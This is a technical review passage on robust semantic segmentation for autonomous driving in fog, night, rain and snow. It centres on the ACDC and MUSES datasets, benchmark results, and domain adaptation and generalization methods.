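ACDC's images come from several days of filming, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. Each recording has only one kind of difficulty, so the fog, rain and snow images all come from daytime and the night images contain no fog, rain or snow. The dataset includes only the stretches where the condition was intense, so a score on ACDC is weak evidence of how a model handles drizzle or light mist, which drivers meet far more often.

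For every bad-weather recording, the team drove exactly the same route again by day in clear weather and used GPS to pair the images. Pairing each image with the nearest point on the other drive would fail wherever the route contains a loop, because the car passes the same spot twice and may face a different way each time. The team's algorithm therefore matches the two drives as a whole. Let d(i, j) be the distance between position i on the bad-weather drive and position j on the clear one. The lowest total distance for matching the first i positions, with the last of them matched to j, is

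C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest C(i − 1, k) with k ≤ j

The condition k ≤ j keeps the matches in driving order. The algorithm computes these values from the start of the drive to the end, then traces the matches back from the lowest final value. The paired images show the same place from roughly the same viewpoint, but with different traffic.

The team then hand-picked complex and varied scenes and divided them into 1,600 training, 406 validation and 2,000 test images. They split the images by location across all four conditions, so a street in a snowy training image can't appear in a nighttime test image.

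### Labelling what the annotators couldn't see

Cityscapes leaves void pixels out of the test, which in bad weather would exclude many of the hardest parts of the image. To avoid this, ACDC's annotators worked in two stages. In the first, they used only the bad-weather image and left every doubtful pixel blank. In the second, they compared it with a clear-weather image of the same place and the original video, filled in blanks and corrected mistakes. A patch of snow left blank in the first stage might be labelled "road" in the second because the clear image shows asphalt there.

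Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image, more than twice as long as for Cityscapes. According to Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool's supplement to *ACDC*, annotators had 20 minutes for the second stage and dealt first with road users and distant or unclear objects. About 85% of all pixels kept their label from the first stage, 7.5% got a new or corrected one in the second, and 7.5% stayed unlabelled.

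The second-stage labels count towards the mIoU, so a model loses points for mislabelling areas that a trained person couldn't identify from the image alone. Counting them is reasonable for a safety test, since a pedestrian hidden by glare is still on the road. It also makes ACDC's labels stricter than those of Cityscapes, which must explain some of the drop in scores between the two datasets. The team recorded which pixels changed in the second stage, and researchers can use this to test a model's confidence.

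### The 2021 results

Sakaridis and colleagues tested two DeepLabv3+ networks, one trained on Cityscapes and the other on ACDC's training images from all four conditions. The table gives mIoU in percent. The last row is calculated from the pixels of all test images together, so it isn't the average of the rows above.

| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
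| Fog | 45.7 | 69.1 | 23.4 |
| Night | 25.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 74.1 | 24.1 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 69.6 | 27.6 |
| All | 41.6 | 70.0 | 28.4 |

Both versions did worst at night, when the gap between them was also widest. Training on simulated fog was little help in real fog. A network trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6% in ACDC's real fog, slightly less than the 46.4% scored by RefineNet trained on clear Cityscapes images.

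HRNet, one of the strongest networks of the time, did worse than DeepLabv3+, scoring 80.4% on Cityscapes and 35.3% on ACDC. The older RefineNet scored 43.7% on ACDC. But when Sakaridis and colleagues trained each network on ACDC, HRNet scored 75.0% and RefineNet 65.3%. They suspected that HRNet had enough capacity to fit the peculiarities of Cityscapes too closely.

To test this, they trained HRNet on both datasets together. It reached 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as good as a separate network for each. So HRNet was large enough to handle both clear weather and snow, and its 35.3% came from missing training data. A single HRNet could also handle all four ACDC conditions. It scored 75.0% when trained on all of them, while four specialists, each trained and tested on one condition, reached 70.9% together, though each specialist had only 400 training images.

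Training on 100 labelled ACDC images gave DeepLabv2, an older network, more than half the improvement that training on all 1,600 did. It scored 38.0% after training on Cityscapes, 47.1% with the 100 ACDC images and 55.3% with the full set.

### Which classes fail

The next table shows how the weather affects class scores. The first number in each cell is the IoU of DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes, and the second is the IoU of a DeepLabv3+ specialist trained only on the given condition.

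| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 82.3 / 93.8 | 73.0 / 94.7 | 74.4 / 92.8 | 73.9 / 91.9 |
| Sidewalk | 57.6 / 77.4 | 20.8 / 75.9 | 29.8 / 77.4 | 32.6 / 70.9 |
| Terrain | 44.1 / 74.6 | 16.1 / 30.3 | 32.8 / 50.8 | 4.1 / 47.0 |
| Traffic sign | 54.5 / 71.7 | 23.0 / 54.4 | 55.6 / 75.9 | 54.4 / 74.5 |
| Sky | 90.0 / 98.2 | 6.6 / 84.2 | 97.2 / 98.6 | 87.0 / 97.6 |
| Person | 9.6 / 53.5 | 19.2 / 67.4 | 36.7 / 70.8 | 25.1 / 78.2 |
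| Bicycle | 37.5 / 40.1 | 13.7 / 49.8 | 40.0 / 66.1 | 31.2 / 69.4 |

Among the specialists, road and sidewalk scored lowest in snow, which covers both and makes them look alike. People and bicycles scored lowest in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues think fog makes small objects hard to recognize because distant ones lose contrast and already cover few pixels. At night, classes that are dark or unlit, such as buildings, vegetation, signs and the sky, scored poorly.

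The Cityscapes-trained network had no black skies in its training images and almost never labelled one correctly. Its IoU for sky was 90.6 points lower at night than in rain, which alone accounts for 4.8 of the 25 points of mIoU between the two conditions. A car can cope with a mislabelled sky, but the network's IoU of 9.6% for people in fog is much more serious.

Rare classes distort these numbers too. The night specialist scored 8.3% on trucks and the rain specialist 67.7%, a difference that alone shifts mIoU by 3.1 points. The night score may be low because trucks are hard to recognize in the dark, but it may also be low because very few were on the road.

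### Newer models lose less

Scores on ACDC have risen sharply since 2021, including those of models trained with Cityscapes labels alone. The table compares HRNet with two later models. One, Mask2Former, is a transformer-based network that Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues tested in *MUSES*. The other comes from *FRIEREN*, the October 2025 study of federated learning, and started from the pretrained network CLIP.

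| Model | Cityscapes | ACDC, trained on Cityscapes | ACDC, trained with ACDC labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 80.4 | 35.3 | 75.0 |
| Mask2Former (Swin-L) | 83.7 | 65.7 | 76.3 |
| CLIP-based model | 81.86 | 61.85 | 77.89 |

The CLIP-based model beats HRNet by only 1.5 points on Cityscapes but by 26.6 on ACDC. The scores in the right-hand column have barely changed, so most of the progress has been in performing well in bad weather without bad-weather labels.

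Pretraining on huge web collections can't fully explain the gain. Brödermann and colleagues' Mask2Former, which was pretrained only on ImageNet's labelled everyday photographs, scored higher on ACDC than the CLIP-based model. Sakaridis and colleagues report 56.8% for a Cityscapes-trained model with a SegFormer backbone. Much of the gain seems to have come from the design of the network and the way it was trained.

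The drop is starker in panoptic segmentation. Its usual measure, panoptic quality (PQ), counts a predicted segment as a match if its IoU with a true segment exceeds 50%. PQ is the sum of the matches' IoUs divided by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed segments. Trained on ACDC, Panoptic-DeepLab scored 49.4% and Mask2Former 49.8%. Trained on Cityscapes, they scored 4.7% and 37.7% on the same images. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that networks that classify whole regions, such as Mask2Former, cope better than those that classify single pixels, such as Panoptic-DeepLab. But K-Net, which also classifies whole regions, scored only 16.7% when trained on Cityscapes, so other factors must matter too.

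Model size and image resolution also matter. *FRIEREN* reports that VLTSeg, a method that retrains a whole vision-language model, scored 59.84% with images of 512 by 512 pixels and 77.91% at 1,024 by 1,024. It attributes the higher score to the resolution, a larger pretrained network and a better decoder (the part that turns internal features into a label map), but this comparison does not separate their effects.

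The 77.91% equals what *FRIEREN*'s smaller model achieved with all of ACDC's training labels. A developer can now get that result without labelling any snowy streets, although the pretraining images very probably include plenty of snow. The larger model might also gain from ACDC's labels. Even with them, bad weather remains harder. ViT-Adapter, the best of the supervised networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested, scored 78.4% on ACDC and 85.2% on Cityscapes.

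### How much of the drop is weather?

Papers commonly treat the drop in performance from Cityscapes to ACDC as the effect of bad weather. The supplement to *ACDC* argues that, because both datasets come from central Europe, location plays no part in the difference and researchers can study visual conditions in isolation. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) likewise argues that the shift between the datasets should be minimal, since both teams collected their images in a similar way. *ICM* (2026) still uses the pair to test the move from normal to adverse weather.

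ACDC differs from Cityscapes in its camera and streets as well as its weather and lighting. Cityscapes used a stereo camera fixed behind the windshield. ACDC used a GoPro Hero 5, a consumer action camera, mounted in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. ACDC also includes highways and rural roads, and its bad-weather images show an average of 1.9 people and 5.1 vehicles, compared with 7.0 and 11.8 in Cityscapes.

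The extended version of the *ACDC* paper provides a proper control by adding labels for 1,503 of the clear-weather images, 800 for training, 203 for validation and 500 for testing. A Cityscapes model's drop in performance on these clear images measures the effect of the new camera and streets, and its further drop on the matching bad-weather images measures the effect of the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues also use the clear images in a new benchmark for adapting models to another sensor, which treats the change of camera as a shift in its own right.

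The control has some flaws. The clear images did not go through the second stage of labelling, so the bad-weather labels include more of the difficult pixels. For fog, rain and snow, the camera's mounting position also changed, which affects the comparison. Night is the cleanest comparison because the camera was outside the windshield both times. Comparisons should also use only pairs in which both images have labels.

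Before these labels existed, *BTSeg* (2023) used a Cityscapes-trained network to label the clear images automatically. Those labels were good enough for training, but they can't serve as a control because they would hide the mistakes that a Cityscapes model makes with the new camera.

Other results show that weather isn't the only factor. Sakaridis and colleagues tested the DeepLabv3+ specialists, including the three trained only on daytime scenes, on night images.

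| DeepLabv3+ trained on | mIoU at night (%) |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25.0 |
| ACDC snow | 38.0 |
| ACDC fog | 40.7 |
| ACDC rain | 46.0 |
| ACDC night | 59.2 |

Training on 400 daytime rain images closed 21 points of the 34-point gap between the Cityscapes model and the night specialist. Some of that gain may have come from the rain, since wet streets are often gloomy and full of reflections. But snow images also closed 13 points and fog images almost 16. All three sets, like the night images, were shot with a GoPro on Swiss roads, which may explain part of the improvement.

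Brödermann and colleagues' results in the opposite direction agree with this. Their Mask2Former trained on ACDC scored 70.9% on Cityscapes, 12.8 points below the version trained on Cityscapes. On ACDC, the Cityscapes-trained version scored 10.6 points below the ACDC-trained one. The drop was thus at least as large when moving into good weather as when moving out of it. Training only on bad weather might make a model worse in sunshine, and ACDC has about half as many training images as Cityscapes. Still, if weather were the main obstacle, the drop should have been smaller when moving into good weather.

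But darkness has a large effect of its own. HRNet lost 35.6 points in ACDC's rain and 59.8 at night. Even if differences in the camera and streets caused the whole loss in rain, about 24 points of the loss at night would remain unexplained. The camera's different mounting position and a different mix of objects could account for some of that, but probably not most of it.

### Dark Zurich and combined conditions

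For night alone, researchers also use Dark Zurich, an earlier dataset with 201 night images finely labelled in the same 19 classes. It pairs its images with clear daytime views, which helped annotators label dark areas. The labelled images are too few to train a network, so researchers use the dataset mainly for testing and as a source of unlabelled images for adaptation.

GCMA, one such adapted model, was trained on Cityscapes and Dark Zurich. It scored 42.9% on ACDC's night images, while the best of the five models trained on Cityscapes alone reached 30.1%. It also scored 53.8% in daytime snow, 10.5 points above the best of those five. Pictures of Zurich at night probably taught it little about snow but may well have taught it about Swiss streets, so the effects of darkness and place are again hard to separate.

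Real weather also comes in combinations, which ACDC excludes by design. *BTSeg* describes a test set called ACG, whose 922 images come from four other datasets and include some mixed conditions, such as rain at night. ACG is a demanding final test, but its images come from so many cameras and places that it is poorly suited to finding out why a model fails.

### What extra sensors add

MUSES covers such combinations more systematically and adds other sensors. Brödermann and colleagues recorded it in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023. Of its 2,500 labelled images, 500 are from clear days, 1,000 are from days with fog, rain or snow, and 1,000 are from nights, split equally between clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The Cityscapes-trained Mask2Former that scored 65.7% on ACDC scored 58.9% on MUSES, while a Mask2Former trained on MUSES scored 77.1%.

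Besides an ordinary camera, the car carried lidar, which works in the dark; radar, which is robust in any weather; and an event camera. The event camera records changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures, so it copes with very dark and very bright scenes. The team put the two cameras in a waterproof box with a water-repellent window and wiped the window regularly, which rarely happens on ordinary cars.

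Labelling took 4.6 hours per image, again in two stages. In the second, the annotators could also consult the lidar and event data and the clear-weather drive, and they ended up with about one and a half times as many objects as in the first. The same predictions from a camera-only Mask2Former scored a PQ of 58.0% against the first-stage labels and 46.9% against the final ones.

Brödermann and colleagues then gave the network additional sensors. The table shows PQ in percent. The weather columns include both day and night.

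| Input | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 | 53.6 |

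Using all four sensors instead of the camera alone raised PQ by 6.7 percentage points overall, 4.7 by day and 10.3 at night. With all four, the network did slightly better at night than it did by day with only the camera. Lidar was the most useful single addition, providing 5.8 of the 6.7 points.

The gain was smallest in fog, at 3.8 points. Fog droplets scatter laser light as well as daylight, and 22% of the labelled objects in fog returned no lidar points. Radar added 3.0 points in fog, less than lidar's 3.4, although radar should have the advantage there. Brödermann and colleagues combined the sensors in a simple way and expect specialized designs to do better.

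Two features of the experiment may overstate the benefit of the extra sensors. Each sensor added its own branch to the network, so the versions with more sensors were also larger, and a camera-only network of the same size might have closed part of the gap. The annotators also used lidar and event data to find objects that the camera image didn't show. A network with access to the same data is more likely to find those objects, which is the purpose of carrying the sensors, but any object that none of the sensors detected is absent from the labels, so missing it doesn't lower the network's score.

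## Attempts to close the gap by adaptation and by broader training

For about ten years, researchers have tried to recover the accuracy that models lose in new places and bad weather. Their methods also help identify the causes of the loss. If a method changes only the colours of the training images and recovers half the lost accuracy, colour probably caused much of the loss. That reasoning fails when a method changes the network, the image resolution and the training data at once, as many recent ones do.

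### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on a model's error on the target, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts among the cornerstones of the field. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies the result to text, writes it in this form, here with λ as the last term:

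ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

For a segmentation model h, ε_S and ε_T are the shares of source and target pixels that it labels wrongly. The distance d between the two domains is based on how often two models of the same type disagree with each other. It is twice the largest difference, over all such pairs, between the disagreement rate on the source and the rate on the target. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines λ as the combined source and target error of the best joint model, the single model that minimizes this sum.

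The proof gets the formula by adding three limits. On the target, h can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½·d more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The formula rarely gives a useful number for a large network. Two such networks could agree on every Cityscapes image and disagree on every night image, which would make d equal to 2 and allow an error of 100%. The formula also measures error per pixel, whereas mIoU gives every class equal weight. Researchers use it mainly as a guide, trying to reduce the source error by ordinary training and the distance by making the domains look more alike.

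Neither approach reduces λ if the two datasets label the same thing differently. Suppose bike lanes make up 2% of the pixels in both datasets, but one labels them as road and the other as sidewalk. A model that treats all bike lanes alike must get them wrong in one of the datasets, so its combined error is at least 2%. A flexible network could learn to recognize the camera and apply a different labeling rule for each dataset, but it could never learn the target's rule from source labels alone. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that if λ is too large, a model trained on the source can never be approximately right on the target. Measuring λ usually takes some target labels, which a developer in a new city lacks.

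A single model seems able to do well on both Cityscapes and ACDC. The HRNet that the ACDC team trained on both datasets did about as well on each as a network trained on that dataset alone. The difficulty is finding such a model using only Cityscapes labels.

A missing class causes errors just as a conflicting label does. A network whose 19 outputs don't include traffic cones gets every cone wrong if the test includes them. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, avoid a fixed list by using a model pretrained on images and text to compare image features with class names. They trained it on only seven Cityscapes classes. It averaged 55.8% mIoU on ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas with all 19 classes, and 53.2% on a second group of test sets with 58 classes in total. The second group includes construction sites and street images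 into which an image generator had painted animals and household objects, so the small difference doesn't isolate the effect of the extra classes.

Training on more classes did not make up for unfamiliar images. Zhao and colleagues trained an older method, CAT-Seg, on 118,000 general photographs with 171 classes, which covered 17 of the 19 driving classes. It scored 31.6% on the 19-class tests, compared with 49.3% when trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with seven classes.

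### Making the features of two cities indistinguishable

Adversarial alignment tries to reduce the distance d by training two networks against each other. Chen and colleagues used it in their 2017 study of Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei. One part of their segmentation network, the feature extractor, turns an image into a coarse grid of features. A second network, the discriminator, estimates for each grid cell the probability p that it came from Cityscapes rather than the new city. The discriminator learns by minimizing

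L_D = −Σ_source log p − Σ_target log(1 − p)

and the feature extractor by minimizing the same expression with the roles reversed:

L_inv = −Σ_source log(1 − p) − Σ_target log p

If the discriminator gives a Cityscapes cell p = 0.9, its loss for that cell is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, while the extractor's loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Training therefore changes the extractor's features until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the cities. The network also continues to train on the Cityscapes labels, which stops it from producing the same features for every image.

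Matching the overall feature distributions of the source and target can cause new errors when their mix of classes differs. Suppose vegetation covers 10% of the source and 30% of the target. If the features of both have the same distribution, the network will label 10% of the target as vegetation and mislabel at least 20% of the target's pixels. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* also warns that features common to both domains do not guarantee a low target error.

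Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding a separate discriminator for each class. The new cities had no training labels, so the researchers used the network's own predictions to assign cells to classes. They also downloaded Street View images of the same places taken at different times. Areas that matched in both images were probably buildings, roads or other fixed objects, so the method ruled out classes such as car and person there.

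Global alignment raised mIoU by an average of 2.6 points over the four cities, the class discriminators added 0.9, and the fixed-object check added 0.6. The total of about 4 points is a little under half of what further training on 90 labelled local images gained. Motorcycles alone contributed about a quarter of it.

The weakness of global alignment shows in the sky class, where IoU fell by 5 to 10 points in all four cities, although training on local labels raised it in all four. Sky may fill a different share of the image in Street View's roof-camera photos than in Cityscapes, which would cause the same kind of error as in the vegetation example. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

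### Restyling the training images

Another approach changes the source images but keeps their labels. Fourier Domain Adaptation (FDA) does this without training a separate network. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). The coarsest patterns carry much of the overall colour and lighting, while the phases carry much of the layout.

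FDA replaces the amplitudes of the coarsest patterns in a Cityscapes image with those from a target image. It keeps all the phases of the Cityscapes image and transforms the result back into an image. A sunny Cityscapes street can take on the dark tones of a night photograph while its cars and sidewalks stay in their labeled positions.

The ACDC team compared FDA with seven other adaptation methods in 2021, all on the same DeepLabv2 network. Six of the eight did worse than the unadapted network, which scored 38.0%. CLAN, an adversarial method, gained one point, and FDA reached 45.7%. Trained on all the ACDC labels, the network reached 55.3%, so FDA closed about 45% of the gap. FDA scored slightly below a network trained on 100 labelled ACDC images.

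The team also adapted a separate network to each weather condition. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| ACDC images | No adaptation | FDA | Trained on ACDC labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.5 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 32% |
| Night | 30.1 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 46% |
| Rain | 44.5 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 67% |
| Snow | 40.2 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 40% |
| All, one network | 38.0 | 45.7 | 55.3 | 45% |

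FDA helped most in rain and least in fog, which fits what it can change. It can adjust colour and brightness over the whole image, but it takes no account of distance, and fog hides distant objects more than near ones. It also can't cover the kerb with snow, although it can make a road paler.

ACDC's camera renders colours differently from the Cityscapes camera, and FDA corrects for this difference as well as for the colour changes caused by weather. The gains therefore don't show that colour accounts for 45% of the effect of weather. Testing FDA on ACDC's clear-weather images would show how much of the gain came from correcting for the camera.

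The failure of the other methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the ACDC team ran them with their default settings, which their developers had mostly chosen for adapting from computer-generated to real images. Some might have worked with settings chosen for bad weather, but choosing those settings without target labels is itself difficult.

### Learning from the model's own labels

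Self-training uses a model's predictions on unlabelled target images as if they were correct labels, called pseudo-labels. DAFormer (2022) made a version with a teacher and a student popular. Both start as copies of one network, and training repeats four steps:

1. The teacher labels a target image, for example a street in snow.
2. Software cuts about half the classes out of a Cityscapes image and pastes them, with their correct labels, onto the target image.
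3. The student trains on the mixed image, and on ordinary Cityscapes images as well.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, so that the teacher changes slowly and its labels stay fairly stable.

The mixed image is M·x_S + (1 − M)·x_T, where x_S is the source image, x_T is the target image, and the mask M is 1 for pixels taken from the source and 0 elsewhere. The same mask combines the correct source labels with the labels the teacher model predicts for the target image.

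HRDA, from the same researchers, adds detailed views of small parts of the image to a coarser view of the surroundings. MIC hides patches of the target image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's labels for the complete image. When part of a sidewalk is hidden, the student has to infer it from the road and buildings next to it.

The danger is that the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. CRST, an older self-training method in the 2021 comparison, raised the IoU for sky from 44.2% to 76.8% but lowered it for trucks from 29.8% to 3.7% and for bicycles from 35.8% to 8.6%. Self-training can favour common, easy classes in this way, so newer methods control which classes the student trains on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, train a small additional network to choose which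 classes the software pastes. The network receives a reward when a class has similar features in both domains and is easy to tell from other classes.

The HeuSCM method reached 72.9% on the ACDC test set in March 2026, 27 points above FDA. A comparison within each type of network shows that most of that increase didn't come from choosing classes more cleverly. DAFormer and HRDA are complete adaptation methods that later methods use as starting points.

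| Starting point | Score of the starting point | With Refign | With HeuSCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, not adapted | 38.0 | 48.0 | 58.7 |
| DAFormer | 55.3 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| HRDA | 68.0 | 72.1 | 72.9 |

HeuSCM's score varies by 14 points depending on the system it starts from. Wang and colleagues built HeuSCM on an earlier method, Refign, which comes within a point of HeuSCM on the two newer systems. When they added their components to Refign one by one, the score on the ACDC validation images rose by a total of 1.6 points, from 71.1% to 72.7%.

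The much larger contribution that the first row suggests is hard to trust, because HeuSCM beats Refign by 10.7 points on the test images but by only 0.3 points on the validation images (56.1% against 55.8%). A difference between the two Refign models, or in how their developers trained them, is a more likely cause of the large gap than a benefit that nearly disappears on the validation images.

A SegFormer-based model, which uses the same kind of transformer as DAFormer, scored 56.8% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes alone. If the two networks are the same size, DAFormer's adaptation gained nothing in bad weather, and its whole lead over DeepLabv2 comes from its better network.

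Refign's 10-point gain over DAFormer is easier to explain, because Refign also uses the clear-weather photographs that ACDC pairs with the bad-weather ones. The network can label a street in good light and transfer those labels to the same street at night. Road and sky, which have much the same outline on both drives, account for 4.3 of the 10.2 points. HeuSCM inherits this use of paired photographs, so its 72.9% requires a second drive along each route in good weather. That is a small requirement for a company preparing to launch in a city, but ordinary adaptation doesn't need the second drive.

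The table also shows that an oracle, a model trained with labels from the target dataset, does not set a firm upper limit. HeuSCM on DeepLabv2 scored 58.7% without ACDC labels, while the 2021 DeepLabv2 oracle scored 55.3% after training on all of them. Since the labels can't have made the older network worse, the newer training recipe must be better in other ways, and a fair oracle would use it too.

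Night remains difficult for these methods. On the Dark Zurich validation images, HRDA scored 42.1%. HeuSCM scored 52.8%, only 0.3 points above the previous best method.

### Adapting while the car is driving

The methods above adapt a model before its release. Continual test-time adaptation keeps adapting it during use, as conditions change from, say, dusk to rain. The model has no labels for the new images and usually no access to its original training data, a restriction that *FRIEREN* also imposes because such data may be private. A simple version updates only the normalization layers, to make the model's predictions more confident. Others use a slowly changing teacher model, average its predictions over several altered copies of an image, and occasionally reset some weights to their original values. These precautions are necessary because a mistake in one update can lead to more mistakes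 in the next, and a model that adapts to a long night drive may do worse the following morning. Researchers often test for this by running the model through ACDC's four conditions repeatedly. Carmakers also face the problem that the model on the road is no longer exactly the one their engineers tested.

### Removing style and adding variety

Domain generalization uses no target images. One approach removes style information from the features. Early studies of image style found that much of it lies in the correlations between feature channels, which whitening removes. If X holds the standardized values of all channels at N positions in an image, their covariance matrix is X·Xᵀ/N, and a whitening loss pushes every off-diagonal entry towards zero.

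Removing all correlations between feature channels also removes some that help to distinguish classes. RobustNet (2021) is more selective, as Schwonberg and Gottschalk explain in their survey. It makes a copy of each training image with altered colours and compares the feature covariance matrices of the original and the copy. Entries that change a lot probably reflect style, so the loss suppresses only those.

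RobustNet, trained on Cityscapes, scored 50.7% on BDD100K and 58.6% on Mapillary Vistas. These scores are about 2 points higher than those of IBN-Net, a simpler normalization method from 2018, on the same kind of network. The improvement required no new data, but it was much smaller than the later gains from different networks.

The opposite approach is to train on so many styles that the model stops relying on any one of them. Methods can alter colours at random or borrow styles from other pictures. A common tool, adaptive instance normalization, changes each feature x from its own mean μ and standard deviation σ to those of a style image:

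x′ = σ_style·(x − μ)/σ + μ_style

A value of 6 in a channel with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 is one standard deviation above the mean. Converting it to a style with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 changes it to 11. The layout stays the same because the values in the channel keep their order.

Some methods in Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey take styles from paintings or ImageNet photographs. CLOUDS uses a language model to write descriptions of traffic scenes, an image generator to turn them into pictures, and a teacher network to label the pictures. DGInStyle generates street images to fit existing label maps, which then serve as the images' labels.

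The best evidence that style variety helps comes from *LASA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a small ResNet-50 with CLIP's pretraining and leaves the network unchanged. During training, the method alters each object's features to match a text description such as "a car in rain". Trained on images from the video game GTA5, the system averaged 44.2% on four other datasets without any of the new components, 50.6% with the text-guided styles, and 52.5% with all the components. On ACDC, the styles alone raised the average from 29.6% to 38.3%.

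The results for WildNet, another method based on style variety, are a reason to treat published comparisons with caution. In the table by Bai and colleagues, a WildNet trained on Cityscapes scores 28.4% in ACDC's snow, 21 points below RobustNet, although the two are almost equal on BDD100K. In the table by Zhu and colleagues, a WildNet trained on video-game images scores 30.3% in snow and slightly beats RobustNet. A model trained on real streets is unlikely to do worse in real snow than one trained on a game, so the lower score is more likely due to a faulty run or mismatched settings than to the training data.

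### Small modules on frozen foundation models

Since 2024, the leading methods have started from a vision foundation model and changed as little of it as possible. Such a model already has features that work in many conditions, and retraining all of it on 2,975 German street images could overwrite some of them. Rein therefore freezes the pretrained layers and inserts small trainable modules between them.

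Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Tune*, write the general scheme as

f_(i+1) = L_(i+1)(f_i + Δf_i)

where f_i is the output of layer i, L_(i+1) is the frozen next layer and Δf_i is a learned correction. Rein calculates the correction from a set of trainable vectors called tokens. It measures how similar each image feature is to each token, mixes the tokens in proportion to these similarities, and passes the result through a small network. To save parameters, such methods can store the tokens as a product of two thin matrices. A hundred tokens of length 1,024 would need 102,400 numbers, but two matrices with an inner dimension of 16 need only about 18,000.

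Most of Rein's successors change how the pretrained model is corrected. Causal-Tune splits the features into coarse and fine patterns, discards the coarsest and finest, which Zhang and colleagues associate with properties such as brightness and noise, and applies its tokens to the rest. MFuser and SIFR each combine a vision foundation model with a second model pretrained on images and text. SoRA adjusts only the parts of the pretrained weights that matter least for general knowledge. VLTSeg, by contrast, retrains the entire model and still does well, so freezing the pretrained weights isn't essential.

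The table gives recent results for models whose only labelled driving data was Cityscapes. Only the last model was also trained on target images. The ACDC figures for Causal-Tune and SIFR are averages of the scores in the four conditions, and HeuSCM's is its mIoU on the whole test set.

| Method | Pretrained network or starting point | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFuser (2025) | Vision-language and vision foundation models | 65.6 | 78.1 | |
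| DepthForge (2025) | Vision foundation model, with depth information | 66.2 | 75.9 | |
| Causal-Tune (December 2025) | DINOv2, frozen | 66.3 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| LASA (August 2026) | CLIP ResNet-50, frozen | 55.0 | 64.8 | |
| SIFR (October 2026) | CLIP and DINOv2, both frozen | 67.6 | 78.5 | 72.8 |
| HeuSCM (March 2026) | HRDA, adapted with unlabelled ACDC images | | | 72.9 |

LASA is among the newest methods in the table but has by far the lowest scores, because its network is small. It beats RobustNet, which also uses a ResNet-50, by 4 points on BDD100K and 6 on Mapillary Vistas, but it also has the advantage of CLIP's broader pretraining and a newer decoder. The methods with large foundation models score within 2 points of each other on BDD100K and within about 3 on Mapillary Vistas.

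On ACDC, the best models trained without any target images now score about as high as the best model adapted to them. The comparison is imprecise because Zhang and colleagues report results on ACDC's 406 validation images rather than the test set, but HeuSCM also scored 72.7% on the validation images. An adapted foundation model might do better than either. Causal-Tune, SIFR and HeuSCM all score below the 77.9% that VLTSeg reached with larger images. Causal-Tune and SIFR used only 512 by 512 pixels, so resolution may matter more than the design of the modules.

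Progress has been uneven across conditions. The next table lists models trained on Cityscapes in order of publication. HGFormer is a transformer without foundation-model pretraining.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| HGFormer (2023) | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| Rein (2024) | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| Causal-Tune (2025) | 81.3 | 56.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
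| SIFR (2026) | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

Scores have risen by almost 14 points in fog since HGFormer but by only 5 at night. SIFR's night score is at least 16 points below its score in any other condition. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since models trained on ACDC's labels also do worst at night.

A model that does well in bad weather may not do well in other places. HGFormer averaged 65.8% on ACDC but only 53.4% on BDD100K. CMFormer, another transformer of that period, did worse on ACDC (60.9%) and better on BDD100K (59.3%). Rein outperformed both models on both tests, which suggests that broad pretraining helps with several kinds of shift.

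### Cityscapes as the target

Much of this research uses Cityscapes as the unfamiliar target rather than as the training set. The usual training source is GTA5, which has 24,966 video-game images labelled with the same 19 classes. These images take little work to label because software can get much of the label information from the game, and researchers can easily score the results against the Cityscapes labels. Schwonberg and Gottschalk compared more than 40 generalization methods in such settings.

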